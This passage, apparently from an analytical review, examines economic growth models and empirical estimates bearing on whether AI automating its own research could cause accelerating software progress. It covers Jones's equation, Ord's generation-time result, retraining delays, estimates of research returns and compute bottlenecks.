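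METR's time horizons for public models give less support to an acceleration. The doubling time was about 89 days for models since 2024 in the January estimate and about 3.6 months (110 days) in the November one. If the pace had doubled during 2026, the later figure should have been noticeably shorter. But a trend fitted over several years would respond slowly to a recent change, and the two estimates are hard to compare because the tasks changed. The indices may also disagree partly because the strongest points on Anthropic's index belong to models that the public can't use.

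A single doubling of the pace, however, would be a one-time change. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. That would be a second increase within a year, as a growing feedback loop would produce, but the guess depends on the last few unreleased models.

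## Growth models: when a better model makes progress accelerate

A one-time jump and a growing feedback loop look alike in a few months of scores, but they have different causes. Economists study those causes with equations that describe how research effort produces better software. They then assume that the software itself supplies that effort, and work out when progress speeds up. Many start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

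### Jones's equation

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring software efficiency (A) by how much training it takes to reach a fixed result. The training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, A rose 700-fold, doubling about every nine months.

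Jones's equation gives the speed at which A rises:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.74 if λ is 0.8, because people repeat one another's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

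Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed workforce, this rate falls as A rises. If β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four.

If the workforce L grows at a steady rate, software efficiency A can too. Its growth rate stays constant when L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency twice. Most published estimates of r have error ranges that include values both above and below 1.

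### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L = C × A. The proportional growth rate becomes δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). A rise in A therefore speeds up growth by adding researchers, but slows it by using up the easier ideas.

If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. If they are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is larger, r is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table gives an example of each case, with a first doubling that takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

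| | λ = 0.8, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Second doubling | 6.9 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 24 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Total for the first ten | about 10 years | 5 years | just under 3 years |

Progress continues even when r is below 1. In the first column, A grows without limit, roughly as the fifth power of time. A value above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, since the thousandfold gain in the last column still takes almost three years.

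The pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is again 1.25, but each doubling of A raises the growth rate by only 7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the last column.

Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, written here as m. It is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the two tests always agree about whether progress accelerates. The values of r and m usually differ, though. In the last column, r is 1.25 and m is 1.2.

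Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold from a different starting point. Burtsev takes the boost that a small gain in AI capability gives to later research and divides it by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. When capability means the logarithm of A and feedback is immediate, the ratio is λ/β, or r.

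Burtsev's version adds a factor for how much of the potential boost survives the development process. AI-generated improvements may fail evaluation, wait for human review or never reach the next model. If λ/β is 1.25 but 30 per cent of the boost is lost, the effective ratio is 0.875 and progress slows. So even an AI that is good enough at research to accelerate progress may not do so if its developer's process is too inefficient.

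The ratio can also exceed 1 for an industry even when it is below 1 for each company. Suppose there are two similar companies, and a gain at one leads to a gain 0.7 times as large at the same company in the next cycle. It also leads to a gain 0.4 times as large at the other company, through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If both companies make the same gain, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as much in the next cycle, so the gains grow.

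### A tenfold jump in software efficiency

Suppose AI already does all the research, software efficiency doubles every six months, and a new model suddenly raises A tenfold. According to Jones's equation, this multiplies the proportional growth rate by 10^(λ−β).

With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, that factor is 0.63, so the doubling time lengthens from 6 months to 9.5. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the same jump gives a factor of 1.58, so the doubling time shortens from 6 months to 3.8.

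In both cases, the jump only moves software further along its existing path, because the equation depends on the current value of A and not on how A got there. With r = 1.25, a tenfold gain would have taken about 17 months without the jump, so everything that follows happens that much earlier. With r = 0.8, where progress is slowing down, the gain would have taken about two years, so the jump saves more time.

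In this model, a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, even when the improvements are small, and slows down if r is below 1, however large the jump. Burtsev likewise concludes that rapid capability growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvements are amplifying themselves.

A slowdown of this kind can look like faster progress. After the jump in the r = 0.8 case, A is ten times as high and its percentage growth rate is 0.63 times what it was, so it gains 6.3 times as much each month in absolute terms. A company that counts how many AI researchers it adds each month would see a surge, even though the total takes longer to double.

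Jumps that come from hardware have a different effect. Ten times as much compute for running AI researchers multiplies the growth rate by 10^λ, or 6.3 if λ is 0.8, because new chips add researchers without using up any ideas. A larger training run would do something similar if it produced better researchers that took no more compute to run. But extra hardware leaves λ and β unchanged, so if r is below 1, progress starts slowing again from its new, higher speed. The developer would have to buy more chips to restore that speed, which would make the takeoff partly hardware-driven.

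### Crossing the automation threshold

This assumes that AI was already doing the research before the jump. The important exception is a jump that takes AI past the automation threshold. Below the threshold, labour is a fixed number of people, H, and the proportional growth rate is δ × H^λ × A^(−β). Above the threshold, C × A replaces H.

The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of (C × A/H)^λ. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and its new model can do the work of 100,000, growth becomes 40 times as fast with λ = 0.8. This speed-up doesn't depend on β, so it happens whether r is above or below 1.

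The exponent on A also changes, from −β to λ − β. This matters even if AI only matches people at the same cost, so that C × A equals H and research doesn't immediately speed up. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, a further tenfold rise in A would cut the growth rate to 0.16 of its old value if the same people were still doing the research, but would raise it to 1.58 times its old value if AI were doing it.

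Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which also covers partial automation, growth accelerates if a 1 per cent rise in A increases the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent in total. With β = 0.8, existing software contributes 0.2 per cent directly, so better AI researchers must contribute more than 0.8 per cent. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models 0.9 per cent more capable. If this adds a proportional 0.9 per cent to the rate of discovery, the total is 1.1 per cent and progress accelerates. If it adds only half as much, because people still do important parts of the work, the total is 0.65 per cent and progress doesn't accelerate.

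In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much one definition of full automation would immediately speed up software progress. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. They assume that labour is half of the research input and experiments are the other half. Faster thinking then speeds up progress 5.5 times, while greater numbers speed it up only 2.8 times because parallel researchers' work overlaps, for a combined speed-up of 15 times. After considering surveys and other methods, they settle on a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

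An eightfold speed-up would matter a lot even if r were below 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that software was doubling every three months beforehand, by a measure that counts improvements in capability as well as running costs. The speed-up would cut that to about 11 days. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take about 5 per cent longer than the last under their other median assumptions. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would still take less than five months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. If that gain were enough to carry AI far beyond human level, a jump past the threshold could cause a fast takeoff even though progress was slowing throughout.

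This is the model's best argument that a jump would lead to a takeoff, but it requires a sudden increase in research labour. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that weaker AI systems may already have sped up research and found the easiest improvements, leaving less for the first fully automated system to add. The size of the speed-up also depends on what counts as full automation, which could mean anything from 10 to 100,000 times as much labour. If AI takes over research tasks gradually, the speed-up may be spread over years.

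Another problem is that λ describes research teams that grew gradually. Jones's equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, build and test improvements in sequence.

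Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If a company goes from 1,000 researchers to a million, λ = 0.8 implies that progress becomes 250 times as fast. If its tools for dividing and combining work can handle only 10,000 researchers, progress becomes 6.3 times as fast. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share records instantly, so Trammell thinks this limit might jump when AI takes over the research.

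Later progress depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress can still accelerate, but less sharply. If it rises even more slowly, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising. We can't tell which case applies from estimates of r alone, because past research teams were small enough that coordination was probably not the main constraint.

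### Ord's result on generation time

When r is above 1, Jones's equation implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. In the example with r = 1.25, the doubling times of 6, 5.2, 4.5 months and so on add up to only 46 months. This growth is hyperbolic, like the curve for British warships, and its graph approaches a vertical asymptote. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

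Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. The equation can still be useful if it fits over a wide range before growth reaches some limit, just as exponential growth describes a population well until overcrowding sets in. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord asks whether accelerating growth has to approach a vertical asymptote.

Growth can be faster than exponential without having a vertical asymptote, even when feedback is continuous. If the rate of change of A is A × log A, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. Ord tests for an asymptote by adding up the time A needs for each small step upwards. If the total stays finite as A increases without limit, A becomes infinite on a definite date. The total is finite when the rate of change is A^1.001 and infinite when it is A × log A. Only a narrow range of equations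 produces faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote, so on this evidence alone the distinction would have little practical importance.

It becomes important when Ord accounts for the time each cycle takes. In Jones's equation, every improvement helps with research immediately. In practice, each improvement is delayed by one generation time, because an AI system must finish building its successor before the successor can contribute.

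Suppose that each generation takes three months and that the first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, A is 32,768 times its starting value, and growth is much faster than exponential. But with a fixed generation time, there can't be a vertical asymptote, because only finitely many generations can finish before any given date and each makes a finite gain.

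Ord proves that an asymptote requires two conditions. The Zeno condition is that the generation times add up to a finite total. The boundlessness condition is that A would eventually pass any given level if the generations continued forever.

This is because, if both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish before some date, and A passes every finite level by that date. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish by any date. If A has an upper bound, even infinitely many generations can't raise it past that bound.

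In Solomonoff's speed explosion, speed doubles after 2 years, then 1 year, then 6 months, and so on. This meets both conditions, because the times add up to 4 years and speed has no upper bound. But generation times can approach zero without producing an asymptote. If generation n took 2/n years (2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on), the total time would grow without limit.

The gains can get smaller each generation. Adding 1 to A in the first generation, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on is enough, because those gains add up to infinity. An asymptote therefore depends mainly on shrinking generation times, and increasing gains can't produce one without them.

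Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. If the minimum were three months, the first four doublings in Solomonoff's example would still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, but every later one would also take ¼ of a year. After four years, computers would be 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and from then on their speed would grow exponentially, increasing 16-fold each year.

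Ord considers a similar sequence plausible for AI. Growth would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as automation shortened the generation time. This acceleration would be a transition between two growth rates, ending when the generation time reached its minimum. Growth would then continue at a high but constant rate until A neared its ceiling and progress levelled off.

None of this rules out a takeoff within months, since progress can be very fast without approaching an asymptote. Ord still told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, but that is his overall judgement and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

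Burtsev includes the delay in a continuous equation and finds a related limit. A small extra advance can grow by at most the threshold ratio in each development cycle, however much research a company does. With a ratio of 1.25, it can grow at most 2.4-fold in a year if the cycle is three months, and almost 15-fold if the cycle is one month. Shortening the cycle can therefore matter much more than adding researchers.

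### Training runs as a minimum generation time

Training is the obvious source of delay for AI models. If the largest runs always took three months, developers could produce only four fully retrained generations a year.

When researchers double training efficiency, the developer normally trains a more capable model in the same time, but it could instead train an equally capable model in half the time. Shortening a three-month run to three days this way would take a 30-fold gain, or almost five doublings, and none of those doublings would make the model more capable.

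Having to retrain models from scratch slows acceleration but does not stop it. As a rough central case, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which is what Jones's equation gives with λ = 1 and β = 0.8. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling, or 20 per cent more doublings. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double after a single doubling of software, it takes two, so retraining slows the most explosive scenarios the most.

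The delay is much greater if AI suddenly takes over research while training runs are still long. Forethought also built a simple simulation that starts with research fully automated and software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the simulation.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
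|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With a 100-day run, retraining makes the process about three times as long. The simulation can reach infinity only because it retrains the AI continuously. Separate training runs with any fixed minimum length would remove the asymptote, by Ord's theorem, so the simulation probably understates the delay near the end.

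The comparison weakens the case that a sudden jump would lead to a very fast takeoff. Gradual automation gives developers time and reason to shorten their training runs, but if automation arrives with one unexpectedly good model, they begin the takeoff with runs designed for the earlier, slower pace of progress. Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or other kinds of improvement are large.

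More chips can't shorten training indefinitely. As Trammell explains, training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but making each one finish sooner takes faster chips or better methods. Starting the next training run before the current one ends also helps less than it seems, because AI researchers can't benefit from a better model until its training is complete.

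Developers can improve an existing model without fully retraining it, by repeatedly training it further, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Such gains could make a takeoff faster than Forethought's simulation suggests, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much improvement these methods can deliver. If developers run out of ways to improve one underlying model, they will have to train a new one.

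### Efficiency and capability

In Jones's equation, better software counts as more researchers, which is easiest to interpret when the software needs less compute to run. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He considers the equation something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

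Davidson and Houlden include capability gains by converting them into numbers of copies. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how useful the improvement is for research. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability gains, and call that assumption potentially questionable. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, so a capability jump could contribute far more to research than the equation implies.

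For the same reason, a benchmark result can't go straight into the jump calculation. A model with four times its predecessor's time horizon doesn't necessarily have four times its predecessor's A. The longer horizon might be equivalent to having ten times as many researchers if it comes with better judgement about which experiments to run, or to adding hardly any if it comes from skills that research rarely uses.

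The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, much as Chalmers separated G from H. AI could become extraordinarily good at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data or human judgement. Progress in software efficiency would then accelerate without a takeoff in the usual sense.

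Even within AI research, the easy improvements may run out first. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient reduces total compute from 100 units to 55, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it infinitely efficient would reduce the total to 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. It would look like the start of runaway growth, then end when the other stage became the bottleneck.

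### The ceiling on software efficiency

Jones's equation puts no upper limit on A, but real software can only improve so far. Davidson and Houlden point out that a basic calculator will never have enough computing power to perform like a top human expert. They guess that software will be between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude from its limits when AI first fully automates AI research, and they consider this range one of the most uncertain parts of their analysis.

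In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.25 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away, r drops to 1 after eight doublings, when software is 256 times as efficient. Progress accelerates until then and slows down over the remaining 32 doublings. If r starts at 2, progress accelerates for half of the doublings. The linear decline is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say returns might fall much sooner or hold up until software is close to its limit.

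With a ceiling, a jump in software efficiency also lowers r, an effect that Jones's original equation leaves out. A tenfold jump uses up 3.3 doublings. In the example where r starts at 1.25, r falls to about 1.15, and fewer than five doublings of acceleration remain. A 256-fold jump would skip the accelerating phase entirely, and progress would start slowing as soon as the jump was over.

Some jumps could instead raise the limit on further improvement. Burtsev also expects amplification to end as a research approach nears its limits, but notes that a major scientific or architectural advance could extend those limits or strengthen the feedback. Such an advance could start an acceleration that the old values of λ and β would have ruled out. To distinguish it from a jump that only uses up the remaining improvements faster, researchers would have to measure how much effort the next few doublings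 took.

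## Estimates of research returns and compute limits

Economists estimate r, the returns to research effort, from the effort behind past doublings of software efficiency. The published estimates are far from precise, and even a precise one might not apply to a software-driven takeoff. In the past, people did almost all the research and the supply of chips grew quickly, and neither would be true in a takeoff.

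### Estimates of r from past data

When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times for each doubling of effort, so r is about 1.6. Estimates of r therefore depend on what researchers count as software progress and as effort.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early estimate of research returns in computer chess in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their figure as 0.83, with a 95 per cent range of 0.53 to 1.12. At 0.83, progress in chess software would have slowed if programs had done all the research on fixed hardware.

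In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. Ho and Parker Whitfill used records of published papers to measure effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

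| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent range is 0.38 to 2.71. Only their range for language models lies entirely above 1.

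Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast a takeoff might be. Progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months if AI did all the research, the first doubling of software took 4.5 months, and there were no other bottlenecks. But the average λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, since researchers duplicate one another's work, and growth models usually cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

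Ho and Whitfill think the data behind their own estimates are flawed. Language models use residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip layers of a network, which owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting only language papers omits that research, but including all vision papers would add much irrelevant work. The omission distorts r if the omitted fields grew at a different rate from language research. Suppose software and language research both tripled each year, but the wider body of research that language models draw on only doubled. The narrow count would give an r of 1, and the wider count would give 1.6.

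Their data on software progress contain only a single average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. They also doubt the equation, because economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research labour many times over within a few years. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates use training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run finished models.

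As a check, Ho and Whitfill used figures from OpenAI for the years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. If staff are the only research input, r is about 1.3. If compute counts for two-thirds of the input, in line with its share of research spending, r is about 0.96. Whether r is above or below the threshold of 1 therefore depends on how one measures research input.

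Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now be more useful than further statistical analysis of old data. One experiment would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they found. Others would measure how much progress comes from better training data, or whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Tests at the largest scale would require a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

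### Why estimates of software progress differ so much

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes two ways to measure how fast software efficiency improves. The simpler one is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. Because there are few models at each level, unusual comparisons can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year. That rate is implausible, but smaller distortions are harder to notice.

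The other way is to fit a statistical model to the compute, ability and release date of many AI models. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency tripled each year. With updated data, the 95 per cent range for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. A later paper by Ho and others found that efficiency rose 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold a year, depending on the method.

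Such models can also be wrong because of faulty assumptions. Ho based one on the assumption that every company's software was equally good at any given time. Whitfill argued that this is false and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. There is also little public data on how much compute companies use for further training after the main run, where much recent progress has happened. Ho's best guess, including that later training, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

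Replacing a threefold annual gain with a tenfold one roughly doubles r, because ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. An estimate of 1.2 would become 2.5. But the higher rate may apply only to recent years, and the calculation would then also have to use the faster growth in research effort over those years. It also matters whether the gains would have happened without more hardware.

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have risen about a million-fold over that period, yet the two networks are not very different in design. Ho thinks better training data explain part of the gap. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, filter it heavily, and use a lot of synthetic data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability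 with 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the saving for a frontier company, which has no larger model to copy.

The rest may come from improvements that, like the transformer, save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient when it used thirty times as many. The paper extrapolates such comparisons to frontier training runs and accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that 2,700-fold of this came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year. These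 estimates extrapolate a long way, from experiments that used at most about 10^18 calculations to frontier runs that used about 10^23.

If so much of the measured progress depended on growing hardware, existing estimates of r are much too high for a period when the amount of hardware is fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example, in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of software, A. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

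However, an improvement that works best at large scale may not need compute to keep growing. A company that already trains with 10^23 calculations would benefit immediately from a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because compute was growing, and that they would have more reason to look for other kinds if it stopped. Better data might also keep raising performance at a fixed scale, though Ho doesn't know how far that could go.

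Finding another algorithm as important as the transformer might still take a lot of hardware. According to Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and confirm.

### Can research labour replace experiments?

The main objection to a software-driven takeoff is that AI researchers would run short of compute for experiments. The strength of this objection depends on how well more and better research labour can make up for fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, while if σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits output.

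Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies once AI can do all the labour. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if the returns to labour alone exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are too low for this, because multiplying them by labour's one-third share of research spending reduces even the language-model figure from 1.89 to 0.63. If σ is below 1, unlimited labour can raise research effort only to a ceiling, so progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

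The estimate of σ uses 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on how these companies responded as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets relatively cheaper.

The first specification uses employees and research compute as inputs and gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Employees and compute would then be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop a takeoff.

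The second specification replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run on models nearly as large as its frontier models. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. In the theory, σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments have to grow together in fixed proportions, so adding AI researchers without more experiments would not increase research output.

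The two specifications give different answers because calculations got cheaper while frontier-scale experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves while frontier training runs become ten times as large, for example, a frontier experiment costs five times as much. In the first specification, companies bought far more calculations as the price fell, as they would if compute could replace labour. In the second, they kept paying for frontier-scale experiments even though the price rose faster than wages, as they would if labour could not replace those experiments.

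The data can't show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. The second specification could therefore hardly have shown companies running more or fewer of them as prices changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make its result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 per cent into final training runs.

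The first result is also fragile. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. It falls to 0.89, below the threshold, when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

One reply to the compute objection, which Forethought makes, is that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. This helps if useful experiments can stay the same size, but not if they have to match the scale of frontier training. Companies use the same efficiency gains to train more capable models, so a given stock of chips still supports the same number of frontier-scale experiments.

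A better reply is that researchers could learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale reliably predicts the result at full scale, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute for one full-sized run. If AI researchers could get equally reliable predictions at a ten-thousandth of frontier scale, they could run ten times as many tests on the same chips. Scaling laws already allow some predictions of this kind, as Chan and colleagues note. But some ideas that work well in small models fail in large ones, and nobody knows how much better the predictions could get.

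Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers how much software progress could speed up before reaching a ceiling. With σ at about 0.83, which makes labour and compute mild complements, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress about 30 times as fast. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute have equal weight, it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 32 when σ is 5/6, and 1,024 when σ is 10/11. A thirtyfold speed-up would fit two and a half years of progress into a month. Complementarity could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a large burst of progress when AI first takes over research.

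A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this a persuasive objection to the simple formula and moved towards a higher σ. But the objection is weaker if research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which may have changed much less than total compute.

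### Why both capability and efficiency have to improve

The estimates so far treat better AI simply as more labour. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so neglecting some of them limits overall research progress.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 9,000, but only on the tasks within its capability. With σ between tasks at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the model gives the following research output, as a multiple of what the 1,000 people would produce alone:

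| Work AI can supply | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 researchers | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 90,000 researchers | 5.4 | 64 | 91 |

If AI's capability rises from 50 to 90 per cent of research tasks, research output becomes 2.4 times as high. A further rise to 99 per cent adds nothing, because the company has the same amount of AI labour and only spreads it over more tasks. A tenfold gain in efficiency also raises output little while AI can do only half of the tasks, because people have to do the rest. Together, the gains in capability and efficiency multiply output by more than twenty.

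A jump in capability alone therefore speeds up research once but doesn't make it keep accelerating. Ideas still get harder to find, and the AI workforce can't grow to compensate unless AI becomes more efficient to run. Tadepalli proves that progress accelerates indefinitely only if efficiency returns and capability returns are both above 1. Efficiency returns are r applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are how many times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

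To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of how quickly the price of running open models at a fixed test score has fallen, after removing the effect of better hardware, and half to three estimates of training efficiency. Together they give a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold.

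Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons, and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Tadepalli estimates from the human completion times for 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. Software accounts for an estimated 46 per cent of the growth in horizons, and compute for the rest. On these figures, each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold, or 3.45 doublings.

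Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with the inputs drawn from ranges that reflect their uncertainty:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In 37 per cent of the simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, while the reverse was true in only 7 per cent. On this evidence, a capability jump would help to meet the capability requirement, which progress probably meets already.

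Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of a takeoff. The figure depends heavily on which measure of efficiency is used. Efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using the estimate from running prices alone, but about 0.1 using only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

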